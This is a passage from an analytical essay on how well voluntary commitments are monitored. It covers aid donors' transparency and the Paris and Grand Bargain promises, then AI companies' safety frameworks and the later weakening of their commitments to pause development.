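In *A Race to the Top?*, Honig and Weaver (2019) tried to isolate the Index's effect by compiling data on donors' disclosure from 2006 to 2013, before and after the Index began to cover them. Their measure of disclosure did not come from the Index, so it was available for the years before the ranking existed, and an agency could not raise it just by adjusting its files to suit Publish What You Fund's tests.

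In a before-and-after comparison, a general trend toward transparency can look like the effect of the ranking. The US government, for example, issued its Open Government Directive in 2009, and donors discussed transparency at Busan in 2011.

Comparing covered agencies with uncovered ones in the same years reduces this problem. But if the ranking changed what the whole profession considered normal, uncovered agencies would have become more transparent too, and the comparison would miss that part of the ranking's influence. The data also end in 2013, only about two years after Publish What You Fund began to track donors this way.

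Honig and Weaver found that coverage by the Index had more effect on agencies whose main job is aid, such as the US Agency for International Development (USAID), than on those that give aid as a sideline, such as the US Department of Defense. Among aid agencies, it had more effect on those more independent of the politicians above them.

A correction by Honig and Weaver shows how much an agency's independence could matter. In one of their models, the coefficient is −9.0 for coverage by the Index and 38.0 for coverage multiplied by the agency's independence. For an agency that scores 0.5 on independence, the model predicts about ten points more disclosure once the Index covers it. For one that scores zero, it predicts nine points less, which is hard to believe and suggests that the estimates are rough at the extremes. The correction fixed mislabelled figures and model numbers but left the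 estimates unchanged.

Researchers who divide a sample into groups can find a pattern by chance, so these results would deserve less weight if they stood alone, but Honig and Weaver's interviews point the same way. Weaver was not a complete outsider, however. *The promise* (Weaver 2020) mentions that Weaver had recently served as an external reviewer for the Index, and both of Weaver's summaries of the research appeared on Publish What You Fund's website. The organisation cites the study as proof that the ranking can shape norms. The interviews are more direct evidence of this than the statistics, because Honig and Weaver used them to find out why agencies responded.

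### Why officials cared

The senior officials who responded to the Index did so mainly because they worried about their standing among colleagues at other agencies, not because they expected their scores to affect funding. Weaver's 2018 summary reports 465 open-ended interviews with people involved in aid in seven countries, while the article's abstract reports more than 150 with key informants.

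Donors also responded because their officials were in regular contact with the people who did the scoring. The officials learned what was missing from their data, compared notes with other agencies, and gradually came to see meeting the Index's standards as part of doing their job properly. Legislators also had some influence, though less. The Index gave a clear standard to reformers, including some who sat on the committees that approve aid budgets.

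The finding about independence fits this order. If fear of legislators had been the main reason donors responded, the aid agencies most exposed to politicians should have responded most, but they responded least. This is not conclusive, because independent agencies may also have had better data systems or more staff to spare.

Ranking agencies by name also puts pressure on people who can improve the result. The Paris targets were collective, so no single agency had to explain a miss. Publishing data is largely up to headquarters, which can assign a few people to it. The ranking's bands give those people a definite target. Cavenett (2026), in *The goal is “Good”*, interviewed the head of accountability at AFD, the French aid agency, which ranked 35th of 50 in 2024.

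An aid agency's score can change quickly. In 2024 Spain's agency ranked above only China's, and they were the only two with single-digit scores, according to Devex's *The world's donors are more transparent than before, new index shows* (2024). Two years later Spain's score had risen by 57.7 points, the largest gain in the Index's history, according to Forster's *Donors promise new partnerships; their data says otherwise* (2026).

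### Open donors and good donors

Donors were far quicker to publish files, which takes staff time, than to untie aid or pay it through another country's treasury, which means giving up control. The contrast appears when individual donors' places in the 2024 Index are compared with the number of Paris targets that BetterAid, the civil society coalition, found each had met by 2010. The places come from a chart in Publish What You Fund's *Aid Transparency Index 2026 Accreditation Process*.

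| Donor | Paris targets met by 2010 | Place in the 2024 Index, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 7 | 38 |
| Ireland | 6 | 42 |
| Australia | 5 | 48 |
| Sweden | 5 | 16 (Sida) |
| UK | 3 | 11 |
| France | 2 | 35 (AFD) |
| United States | 1 | 3 (Millennium Challenge Corporation), 25 (USAID), 40 (State Department), 46 (health department) |

The two donors with the best Paris records came in the bottom third of the Index, and the donor with the worst record had an agency in the top three. Seven donors are too few to show that openness and good practice conflict, the two lists are 14 years apart, and the Paris count was a shaky basis for ranking. Still, the lists don't support the idea that a donor that publishes a lot about its aid also gives it well.

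Outside scorecards tend to have this gap because outsiders can check what an organization publishes without anyone's permission, but can rarely check its conduct in the same way. Publish What You Fund can download a donor's project data and test it overnight. To learn whether the donor had stopped asking Malawi's health ministry for duplicate reports, it would have to ask the ministry. The AI Safety Index, which scores AI companies, faces the same constraint.

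Weaver raised a related concern in 2020, that the Index measures the supply of data, not its use. Forster (2025), in *The 2026 Aid Transparency Index is canceled. Here's what it means*, did count 19 governments that systematically used IATI data for decisions. The next day, Forster and Tilley (2025) put the number of recipient governments doing so at 14, in *Global aid dataset at risk with cancellation of 2026 Aid Transparency Index*. The World Bank uses the data to track funding gaps in food crises, and citizens in Nigeria use it to question funders. But Malawi's health ministry still relies on its own survey of funders.

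Officials who praised the Index for making their agencies report on time also told Honig and Weaver that it did not always suit their agencies. Some had built systems to satisfy the IATI format that were not the most efficient way for their own agency to be open, and the pressure to conform sometimes discouraged better ideas. Any common standard has this drawback, but without one nobody could compare donors. Weaver suggested adding a check on whether donors use open data in their own decisions and a survey of people in recipient countries on whether the data helps them. Both would bring the Index closer to measuring conduct, but they would cost more than running software on published files.

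### When the agencies pay for the ranking

In March 2025 Publish What You Fund cancelled the 2026 edition of the Index because it could not raise the roughly $300,000 a year it cost. Foundations had paid for earlier editions, with smaller contributions from the European Commission and the British government, and IATI (2023) had agreed to fund the 2024 edition. Forster, the chief executive, blamed foundations' declining interest in how well aid works and the difficulty of crediting any one funder with such a widely spread benefit.

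Forster also warned that donors' data gets worse between editions and improves only when scoring starts again. A charity that is short of money has a reason to say this, but the organisation also changed its rules to deal with the problem. The 2026 edition measures how promptly donors published over 24 months instead of 12, so a donor can no longer neglect its data for a year and then fix it just before scoring. If Forster is right, the ranking had not made good publishing a lasting habit, even after more than a decade.

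Ainsworth (2025) reported in *How the Aid Transparency Index rose from the dead* that the Index was back by June 2025 with a new business model. An agency now pays £17,000 a year for two years to receive feedback, training and a seal that it can display if it scores at least "fair". Sixteen agencies signed up, according to Publish What You Fund's *FAQs*. At the flat fee, they pay a total of £272,000 a year, about enough to cover the Index's old cost. Eighteen major donor governments declined. Publish What You Fund decided to score them anyway, using the same tests but without the practice round.

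An organisation that depends on fees from those it rates has a reason to keep them happy. Publish What You Fund keeps its assessors out of discussions about money, gives every agency the same contract, and lets outside academics settle disputed scores. It also ranks agencies that refuse to pay, so an agency cannot avoid a bad score by withholding the fee. The arrangement still has weaknesses. An agency taking part for the first time can see its final score before deciding whether to be ranked. And for donors that did not pay, the public gets the total and five component scores but not the scores on individual indicators, so critics have less detail about the donors least willing to take part.

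Before the results came out, Publish What You Fund warned that paying agencies might improve more than the others because they would receive advice. Some of the largest changes fit that expectation. Publish What You Fund's *Our Funders* lists Spain's agency. It lists the UK's foreign ministry only as a past supporter, and the ministry's score fell from 82.9 to 69.0. It does not list the German development ministry or its main agency, and their joint score fell from 75.2 to 59.7. But agencies that pay for advice are probably the ones that already meant to improve, and large donors were cutting their aid budgets at the time, so these cases cannot show how much the advice helped.

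Of the 33 ranked organisations, 20 scored "good" or "very good". The largest donors fell short mainly in publishing their plans. The UK, for example, does not publish all of its country strategies or full future budgets for the countries where it works. Forster does not accept budget cuts as an excuse, because a donor that has cut its aid still knows what it now intends to spend. That is fair, though an agency in the middle of cuts may not have settled its plans for each country. A published plan also gives a finance ministry something to hold the donor to, so publishing plans is the form of disclosure that comes closest to the predictability donors promised in Paris and mostly failed to deliver.

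The British case also shows that a government can respond to its critics while its score falls. The foreign ministry had commissioned Publish What You Fund to review the openness of all departments that spend aid. On 14 May, the UK government (2026) published a plan to act on the review's recommendations. Data collection for the Index ended seven weeks later, too soon to show whether the plan had much effect.

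### What became of the gains at USAID

USAID was once the ranking's leading example of an agency that had responded. In 2024 it scored about 66, in the "good" band, and was one of four American agencies in the table. Openness about American aid also seemed to have legal support, since Congress had passed the Foreign Aid Transparency and Accountability Act in 2016.

*U.S. Foreign Assistance* (Kenny and Collinson 2026) describes how the Trump administration ended about 83% of USAID's awards and dismissed nearly all of its 10,000 staff in the first months of 2025. The agency still exists in law, and the United States still gives aid. The State Department is now the only American agency in the Index, with a score of 42.6. Publish What You Fund found no published policy on how the department decides where aid goes, no annual report and no breakdown of its budget. The department's project data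 leaves out budgets and objectives.

The department's score is 23.5 points below USAID's 2024 score, but most of that gap already existed in 2024, when the department scored 48.6 and was more than 17 points behind. Its score has since fallen by another six. American aid became less transparent mainly because the government closed a relatively open agency and left a less open one in charge. The problem may extend beyond what the department publishes, since *Foreign Assistance*, a September 2026 report by the US government's auditor, GAO, found that the department lacked guidance for its decisions.

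Honig and Weaver's account helps explain how little survived. The ranking had worked through officials who cared what other aid professionals thought of them and had enough freedom to act on it. Those officials lost their jobs, and the politicians who dismissed them were not competing for the respect of aid professionals. As the administration dismantled USAID, Elon Musk misrepresented how much of the agency's money reached its intended recipients, and the White House falsely claimed that $50 million of aid had been spent on condoms for Gaza. Published aid data made it possible to rebut both claims, but it did not save the agency.

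## Why did aid monitoring lose force after 2011?

Other checks on donors besides the Aid Transparency Index also ran short of money. The Global Partnership published no global progress report between 2019 and 2026, and the Grand Bargain's yearly independent reports stopped after June 2023. Most of the people Bena interviewed about the Global Partnership thought that donors and recipients had their most useful discussions about accountability between 2005 and 2011, when the Paris surveys and evaluation kept producing new findings.

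After the Busan meeting in 2011, donors let in new members on easier terms, moved much of the monitoring to partner countries, left it to technical staff and became less willing to pay for it. Some researchers think these changes mattered less than the political turn in donor countries against the whole aid effectiveness agenda.

### New members on easier terms

China, India and Brazil were giving more aid by 2011, but the Paris targets had never applied to them as donors. DAC members wanted them in the new Global Partnership, partly to share the burden of reform and partly, in Bena's view, to stay relevant. The Busan negotiators made the commitments voluntary for these newer donors to persuade them to join. Charities, companies and private foundations joined too.

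The Global Partnership's *Nairobi outcome* records that members agreed at their 2016 meeting that each would keep the commitments "specific to their constituency". Only DAC donors remained accountable for the promises made in Paris and Accra, and they pledged to write action plans with deadlines. Bena found in 2025 that those plans had never appeared, and that nobody had reported which of the Busan commitments China and India had chosen to carry out.

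The easier terms didn't keep the new donors involved. China and India attended the first few meetings of the steering committee but neither of the big meetings in 2014 and 2016, and the 2019 progress report has no data from China. They questioned the legitimacy of a body that grew out of the OECD and sat partly outside the UN. DAC members had therefore loosened a common set of promises to attract governments that soon lost interest. When each member chooses its own commitments, a monitor also has little to compare. (The AI companies that signed the Seoul commitments have a similar freedom, since each sets its own risk thresholds.)

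Including civil society did improve the monitoring in one respect. The latest questionnaire asks governments, donors and civil society groups separately about the conditions in which civil society works. Tomlinson (2025), in *Whole-of-Society or Whole-of-Government?*, compared the answers from ten countries. Civil society groups in eight of them said that government consultations on the national plan were badly run, while governments in five said theirs were regular and consistently good. Donors mostly sided with civil society. But donors in more than 60% of the countries said that they themselves consulted often and widely, and civil society groups in almost all of them disagreed. Tomlinson was writing for a coalition of civil society groups and calls the results tentative, but the pattern is still a good reason to ask more than one party the same question.

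The wider membership also changed what the monitoring covered. Eight of the twelve Paris indicators mainly concerned donors' conduct. One of the new framework's four themes is whether parliaments, local governments, companies, trade unions and others take part in development planning. Much of that participation depends on the partner government rather than the donor.

### "Global light, country-focused"

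Donors at Busan also agreed to do less at global meetings and more in partner countries, under the slogan "global light, country-focused". Under this sensible plan, a partner government would present its own figures to the donors in its capital, they would agree on what to fix, and the results would feed into a global report.

According to Bena, donors instead became less involved at both levels. A unit head at a European donor agency called this "a big issue". Partner governments had no guide to running such meetings until May 2024. Donors' local staff often could not change the headquarters rules that caused the problems, and another official told Bena that headquarters refused to change until they saw change in the countries. The OECD's *Making Development Co‑operation More Effective Progress Report 2026* found that few partner countries have good arrangements for holding each side to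 account.

Attendance at the Global Partnership's 2022 summit in Geneva showed that partner countries still cared about the partnership more than donors did. Partner countries generally sent ministers, while donors sent senior civil servants. The only head of state from a donor country was the president of Switzerland, which hosted the summit.

The Grand Bargain has no recipient governments among its members, so its signatories tried to create country-level bodies from scratch, called "national reference groups", in which local organisations could press for the promises to be kept. Groups started in about a dozen countries, but some soon paused. Metcalfe-Hough and colleagues reported in 2023 that signatories disagreed about what the groups were for and that even local organisations did not know what the groups would add. The head of an Asian charity told Bena that the signatories had wasted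 three years on them.

### From ministers to technical staff

Hillary Clinton, then US Secretary of State, and Paul Kagame, Rwanda's president, spoke at Busan. The Global Partnership's first chairs were ministers from Indonesia, Nigeria and Britain. Bena, then in the secretariat, recalls struggling just to keep the Partnership on their agenda. The founders had not settled how to run the Partnership. By the time it had staff and an agreed set of indicators, many senior figures had handed the work to their technical teams.

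The Grand Bargain lost force in the same way. Its first leader, Kristalina Georgieva, was also chief executive of the World Bank and had little time to lead it, while ten working groups dealt with the details. One group produced a standard reporting form, known as 8+3, that would have spared aid agencies from writing a different report for each donor. Few donors adopted it, because the heads of their organisations had never endorsed it and the technical staff who designed it could not make their own organisations use it.

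Staff can, however, always ask for more evidence. In 2016, Grand Bargain donors promised to make 30% of their humanitarian funding flexible within five years. When they hesitated, several agencies produced studies showing that flexible money worked better. The flexible share had not risen by the 2021 deadline, and donors asked for newer studies. Bena calls this the "evidence trap", in which circumstances change before the evidence arrives, so donors can ask again. Donors did have some grounds for hesitating, though. Several told Metcalfe-Hough and colleagues that recipients did not report well enough on how they had used flexible money, which made it harder to defend at home.

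High staff turnover made the repetition worse. When Bena returned to the Grand Bargain in 2024 after a break, few representatives seemed to remember what their organisations had agreed two years earlier.

### Donors pay for the monitoring

Donors finance much of the monitoring of their own promises, so they can weaken it without objecting to it. The Global Partnership paused after its 2018 round to redesign its indicators, then gave countries from 2023 to 2026 to report. Its steering committee also decided to publish a global report every four years instead of every two. A European donor official told Bena that the reports took a lot of work and few people used them. Bena accepts this argument as legitimate but points out that the decision also relieved donors of scrutiny.

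The Grand Bargain's independent reports stopped partly for lack of money and partly because the reviewers suggested a pause. They thought signatories should spend their effort on keeping their promises, since another expensive review would probably repeat the previous recommendations. This advice is more credible because the reviewers stood to lose their next contract by giving it. In their seventh report, they had written that signatories of every kind doubted whether the benefits of taking part justified the work.

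But outsiders can learn from a repeated recommendation that signatories have not acted on it, and they lose that source of information when the reports stop. According to Bena, signatories used the annual meetings more to present good examples after the pause. The pause may also have hurt signatories that had made progress. Metcalfe-Hough and colleagues thought it was wrong to say that the Grand Bargain had achieved nothing, but found the claim hard to rebut because signatories had reported so little usable data.

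A smaller review would have answered much of the objection about cost. The DAC's mid-term check on a donor takes one senior official about a day. A similar check on the Grand Bargain could have recorded each year which earlier recommendations signatories had carried out, without interviewing everyone again. Bena suggests giving the Global Partnership an independent secretariat paid from a pooled fund, mainly to win over newer donors that see the Partnership as the OECD's creation. The fund might also make it harder for any one donor to weaken the monitoring by withholding money, but it would not help if most donors lost interest at once.

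### Fewer countries take part

Seventy-eight countries and territories took part in the last Paris survey in 2011, and 85 completed the Global Partnership's 2018 round, by Tomlinson's count. Only 44 partner governments reported in the 2023–26 round. GPEDC's *Global Partnership Monitoring* says 99 have taken part at least once since 2011, so more than half of them did not take part in the latest round.

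The new timetable may be partly responsible. In 2018 every country collected its data in the same period, but governments can now choose when to take part. This helps ministries busy with an election or a new national plan, but it also makes the work easy to postpone. By May 2025, more than two years into the round, only 16 countries had finished.

Lower participation also makes the results harder to interpret. Only ten of those 16 countries had comparable data from 2018. A global average may now combine one country's data from 2023 with another's from 2025. Monitoring seems to be weakening inside countries as well. According to the OECD, 52 governments reported on their own arrangements for monitoring the effectiveness of development work, and 62% of them recorded a decline.

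### Did politics matter more than design?

Donors may have stopped caring about the Paris principles, in which case no monitoring scheme would have held them to their promises. DIIS's *Has the Paris Declaration Disappeared?*, a 2019 policy brief from a Danish research institute, reviewed ten donors' development strategies and found that they barely mentioned the principles, although the EU and Sweden still stressed some of the core ideas. The ten included Denmark, which had the best record in BetterAid's count of Paris targets. Some donors had turned to results they could show voters at home, and others to commercial interests. CIPS's *Whatever Happened to the Aid Effectiveness Agenda?*, a commentary from a Canadian research centre, reports that some Western ambassadors and heads of aid in Addis Ababa had never heard of the Global Partnership. It argues that donors found it easier to avoid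 the politically sensitive question of why they had not kept to the principles.

The timing supports this explanation. According to DIIS, six of the twelve Paris targets were already off track in 2008, when ministers were still paying attention, everyone used the same indicators and the surveys came out regularly. Donors missed nearly all their targets when monitoring was strongest, so its later weakening cannot be the main reason they failed to change.

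Lundsgaarde and Engberg-Pedersen, who wrote the DIIS brief, also blame the Paris principles themselves. Their full report, *The lost momentum of Aid Effectiveness*, points to countries' different starting points and to conflicts between the principles. Strengthening a ministry, for example, can take years and produce few results in the meantime, which is awkward for a donor that has also promised to manage for results. Donors that co-ordinate well can put more pressure on a government, which may leave it less in charge of its own plans. If they are right, some donors drifted away because the promises were hard to keep at the same time, and better monitoring would have recorded that problem more accurately without solving it.

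But politics cannot fully explain why monitoring lost force, because donors made progress on some promises during the same years. They gave more multi-year humanitarian funding, and their scores on the Aid Transparency Index reached a record in 2024. These changes required donors to give up less control than paying aid through another government's treasury would, so the political climate probably limited which promises they would keep. The recent fall in aid came too late to explain the loss of force. Aid fell by 23.1% in 2025, according to the OECD, six years after the Global Partnership's reports had stopped.

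Politics and design are also hard to separate, because donors' governments helped to choose the design. They accepted looser terms at Busan, sent officials to meetings in place of ministers and let the funding lapse. Most likely, donors did not change mainly because of politics, and the weaker design made it much harder to show that they had not changed.

### Small groups with a deadline

In 2021 the Grand Bargain's signatories tried to revive political engagement by setting up "caucuses", short negotiations among a few signatories on one obstacle. The first four dealt with cash aid, multi-year and flexible funding, the role of intermediaries and funding for local organisations. A senior representative, called a champion, led each one. A fifth, on acting before a predictable disaster strikes, followed later. An academic whom Bena interviewed, speaking of large memberships in general and not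 of the caucuses, thought accountability "works better in smaller clubs". A caucus was closer to a small club than the full Grand Bargain, which had 68 signatories.

According to Metcalfe-Hough and colleagues, most signatories liked the model, but it took a lot of time and some smaller members felt left out. Many were unsure whether a deal applied to them if they had not helped negotiate it.

The caucus on funding has the best claim to have changed something. In July 2022 its members agreed to give 30% more multi-year funding by the end of 2023 than in 2021. The Grand Bargain Secretariat's *Highlights of the 2024 Grand Bargain Self-Reporting Cycle* (2024) lists six donors that said they had done so, including Ireland, Sweden, the European Commission's humanitarian department and the United States. The Commission and the United States had been among the donors that found such funding hardest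 to provide. Several donors also told the independent reviewers that the negotiations had helped them argue internally for multi-year funding. Some large aid agencies, including the UN's refugee and children's agencies, reported high or rising multi-year income, which helps confirm the donors' reports.

Donors could meet the target without changing how they divided their money, however, because it concerned the amount of multi-year funding and not its share of the total. Suppose a donor gives $100 million, of which $40 million is multi-year. If its budget grows by 30% and it divides the money as before, its multi-year funding rises to $52 million and it meets the target. Humanitarian funding did grow in 2022, although Metcalfe-Hough and colleagues found that the multi-year share had also risen somewhat. The secretariat warned that it could do little to verify the figures. The American increase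 probably did not last, since the Trump administration dismantled USAID in 2025.

Less of the benefit reached smaller organisations. Only four of seven UN agencies and ten of 19 international charities said they gave their own partners multi-year funding. The caucus on local organisations reaffirmed the old target of passing 25% of humanitarian money to them. It also agreed on a framework for measuring this, as Humanitarian Action's *Funding for Local and National Actors* describes. The next year, four donors said they had reached 25% through one intermediary. Most donors said they could not fund local organisations directly.

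Other results are themselves only promises. Between 73% and 82% of signatories said they had endorsed the outcomes of each of the first four caucuses, but Bena found that no donor had proposed a meeting to discuss whether anyone was carrying them out. Bena ran the funding caucus and considers caucuses more effective than the rest of the Grand Bargain, so this criticism comes from a supporter. When aid budgets collapsed, signatories agreed on a new list of efficiency measures. ICVA's *Joint Statement on efficiency measures in response to the humanitarian funding crisis* shows that one was to adopt simplified reporting forms such as 8+3, which most signatories could have adopted years earlier.

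By 2025, some members of the Grand Bargain doubted the whole arrangement. *Under pressure* (2025), a statement by NEAR, a network of local aid organisations, called a bargain steered mainly by international organisations ineffective and "no longer legitimate". Guidorzi's *The Grand Bargain Annual Meeting* reports that most signatories still wanted to continue after 2026, but with significant changes. Scott's paper for Oxfam, *Grand Bargain 10 Years on* (2026), judged the progress since 2016 real but fragile and called for the next version to provide more credible evidence of its results.

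### Meetings about the results

The Global Partnership responded by adding a step after data collection, in which partner governments meet with donors and others to discuss their results. By May 2026, 22 governments had done so. At these meetings, donors renewed their promises, and the governments promised to improve their budgeting, statistics and tracking of results.

Bangladesh held its meeting on 31 March 2026. UN Bangladesh's *Bangladesh advances development effectiveness through national action dialogue* (2026) lists as a key outcome an agreement that a government department would lead the writing of a document with actions and timelines. Such a document could be valuable if it named the donor responsible for each action, but at the meeting participants only agreed to produce one.

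Honduras did more. GPEDC (2024) reports that it drafted a new policy on development co-operation and held its first national forum on the subject. But these are steps by the partner government, and neither shows that a donor changed how it gives aid. This has been the pattern since Paris, with partner countries generally doing more than donors after seeing the results.

It is too early to call the meetings a failure, since donors may need a new budget or a new country agreement before they can act. Some of the groups planned their own follow-up, which could reveal broken promises fairly soon. The global figures will take longer, because the Global Partnership's next report will appear around 2030 if it keeps to its four-year schedule. Many of the officials who made promises at these meetings will probably have moved to other jobs by then.

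## What have scorecards of AI companies found?

Aid donors at least agreed on who would check their promises. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments appointed nobody, so outsiders have done most of the checking by reading what the companies publish and scoring it. University researchers have scored companies on their 2023 promises to the White House. SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management, has scored the safety frameworks that companies published around the time of the Seoul summit and after it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades whole companies about twice a year. (Some newer ratings test products instead of promises. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), for example, introduces an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests.)

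OpenAI scored 83% on the White House promises but received a C from the Future of Life Institute. The results differ mainly because the raters used different standards.

### Proof of the White House promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording. For example, the commitment on societal risks becomes four questions, including whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams and whether it takes steps to protect children. The paper scores 16 companies using only what they published by the end of 2024.

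The average was 53%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, scored highest: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Membership may have helped them a little, because two of the 30 indicators, together worth less than seven percentage points, concern a forum for sharing information.

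Companies scored worst on protecting their model weights. The three indicators were cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. The average score was 17%, or about eight of 48 possible points across the 16 companies, and 11 companies scored zero.

Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no public document showing that a company had kept the promise, so a company that scored zero may still have guarded its weights. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company may have good reason to keep its defences secret, since the details could help a thief. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so they have little to protect.

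A score of one can overstate what a company has done, because a company that describes its safety team in a convincing blog post can earn the same point as one that gives its team real power. The 53% could therefore overestimate or underestimate the share of promises that companies kept. It is a better estimate of the share that an outsider could confirm.

The wording of the promises also contained a loophole. The first seven signatories' promises covered only models more powerful than anything on the market in July 2023. Under a literal reading, a company that never built such a model had no promises to keep. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed the threshold to each company's own best model.

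Wang and colleagues could not tell how much the promises had changed companies' behavior, because some companies might have done the same things anyway. They recommend that companies report on each commitment six months after making it, partly to answer this question. The White House had not created a way to monitor the promises.

### Who published a safety framework?

The Seoul commitments contained one promise that anyone could check, which was to publish a safety framework before the February 2025 summit in France. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reported in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) that only three of the 16 original signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had detailed policies before Seoul. In the next edition, dated March 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a framework. There were 20 signatories by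 then, because Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI had joined on 7 February, days before the summit (MLex, 2025).

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, shows which signatories had published.

| | Published a framework | Published something narrower | Published none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed in May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Samsung | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |
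| Joined in February 2025 | Magic, Nvidia | – | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. At most twelve signatories met the deadline, and perhaps slightly fewer, because METR's March count came a few weeks after the summit and would include any that were a little late. An earlier copy of METR's list also marks xAI's framework as a draft. The version xAI now uses dates from August 2025.

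Even so, of the 13 original signatories that had no detailed policy before Seoul, seven had one within ten months. Some might have written one anyway, but the promise probably helped, because it had a deadline and a company could keep it by assigning a few people to write a document.

Progress then stopped, and METR still counted twelve in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies (December 2025 Update)*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June, found that Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) had still not published a framework. METR's count is the most recent evidence for the other four companies in the last column, so one of them may have published since. Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice, which requires it to give a framework to the regulator, so it may have an unpublished one.

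A count of documents doesn't show what they contain. On 19 February 2025 The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracks AI companies' promises, announced that most of the original signatories had not met every component of the promise. It named Meta, xAI and Mistral, although METR's list includes frameworks from both Meta and xAI.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study for SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies and analyses risks, how it decides how much risk to accept, how it reduces risks, and who is responsible. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

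Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" by taking the best score any of the twelve companies achieved on each criterion. A company that matched all of these scores would score 54%, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible for managing risk | 20% | 75% |
| How the company reduces risk | 21% | 54% |
| How it identifies risk | 16% | 47% |
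| How it analyses risk and sets limits | 17% | 39% |

Companies differ most in governance, where they could improve by copying one another. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive in charge of risk, while the median was zero, and appointing one does not require a scientific breakthrough. Copying would help less with setting risk limits, because even the best practice scored poorly. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without explaining how to measure severity.

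The scoring standard was deliberately strict. Aviation has had decades of accidents to learn from, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a field as young as AI safety. They scored only whether the document contained a commitment, not how good it was or whether the company acted on it. A company could therefore raise its score by adding paragraphs, just as a donor could meet some of the Paris indicators on paper.

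SaferAI was also not entirely independent of the companies it rated. Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, said that SaferAI had co-written the framework of G42, one of the twelve companies. Campos founded SaferAI, is an author of the assessment, and led the earlier work from which the criteria come. However, the assessment includes the score, supporting quotations and reasoning for all 780 combinations of company and criterion, so readers can check whether G42 was scored too leniently.

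Precise limits do not help much if the company can ignore them. xAI sets numerical thresholds for biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks, which is more than most companies do. But its framework lets the company release a model if it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks that a benchmark reveals, and does not name who makes that decision. Across the industry, Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to the most important steps, including a pause in development. Outsiders cannot show that a company broke a promise worded this way.

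### Rewriting the promise to stop

In Seoul the companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. They expected their approaches to change and promised to explain any changes publicly, "including their reasons", according to the text that AGORA archives. A company can therefore revise its framework without breaking the commitments if it publicly explains why.

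The revisions came quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), an evidence sheet for its Winter 2025 index, lists the versions in force at the time, and the Summer 2026 index lists the versions that replaced them.

| Company | In force for the Winter 2025 index | In force for the Summer 2026 index |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.2 (April 2026), plus a separate framework for legal compliance |
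| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Unchanged |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1 (July 2025) | Also Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 (April 2026) |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Unchanged |

The institute's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous.

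Anthropic made the clearest change. In February 2026, version 3.0 of its policy replaced binding commitments with recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. Its own plans are less demanding, and some of them are now public goals. In deciding whether to go ahead with a model, Anthropic can consider how its capabilities and safeguards compare with its competitors'. If that comparison plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must both approve.

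Although the current version of the policy promises less about when Anthropic will stop, it has some stronger provisions on disclosure. Anthropic now promises to publish risk reports every three to six months and to commission an outside review about once a year. The reviewers will check whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

OpenAI's change was narrower. Since April 2025 its framework has allowed it to adjust its safeguards in light of the risks that other companies' models already pose. To do so, it must judge that the adjustment will not increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other companies'. The framework still provides for halting development at the highest level of danger. A reviewer objected that the change ties OpenAI's precautions to what competitors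 do.

One reviewer judged that Google DeepMind has effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. The current version still requires an "appropriate governance function" to accept the remaining risk before a public release, but it does not say who makes the final decision. The reviewers said Meta also weakened its commitments to pause, although its new framework describes threats in more detail and now covers loss of control over AI systems. Meta's Chief AI Officer oversees the risk assessments and also approves the release.

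Competition is the main reason these companies have given. Google argued in the framework it published around the time of the French summit that some safeguards have much less social value unless other developers adopt them too, so whether it adopts them might depend on whether others do. Anthropic's policy similarly separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks everyone should do. OpenAI's three conditions imply the same reasoning. Meta's reason for retreating on pauses is less clear, though an earlier version of its framework already limited some security measures to what was "commercially practicable".

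In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all said they supported the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. But as the Future of Life Institute points out, they would stop only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on the same verifiable terms. They did not say what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

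There is a reasonable case for these conditions. If one careful company stops while others continue, a less careful developer may reach the dangerous capability just as soon. A company that knows it would not stop alone is also more honest if it withdraws its promise to do so.

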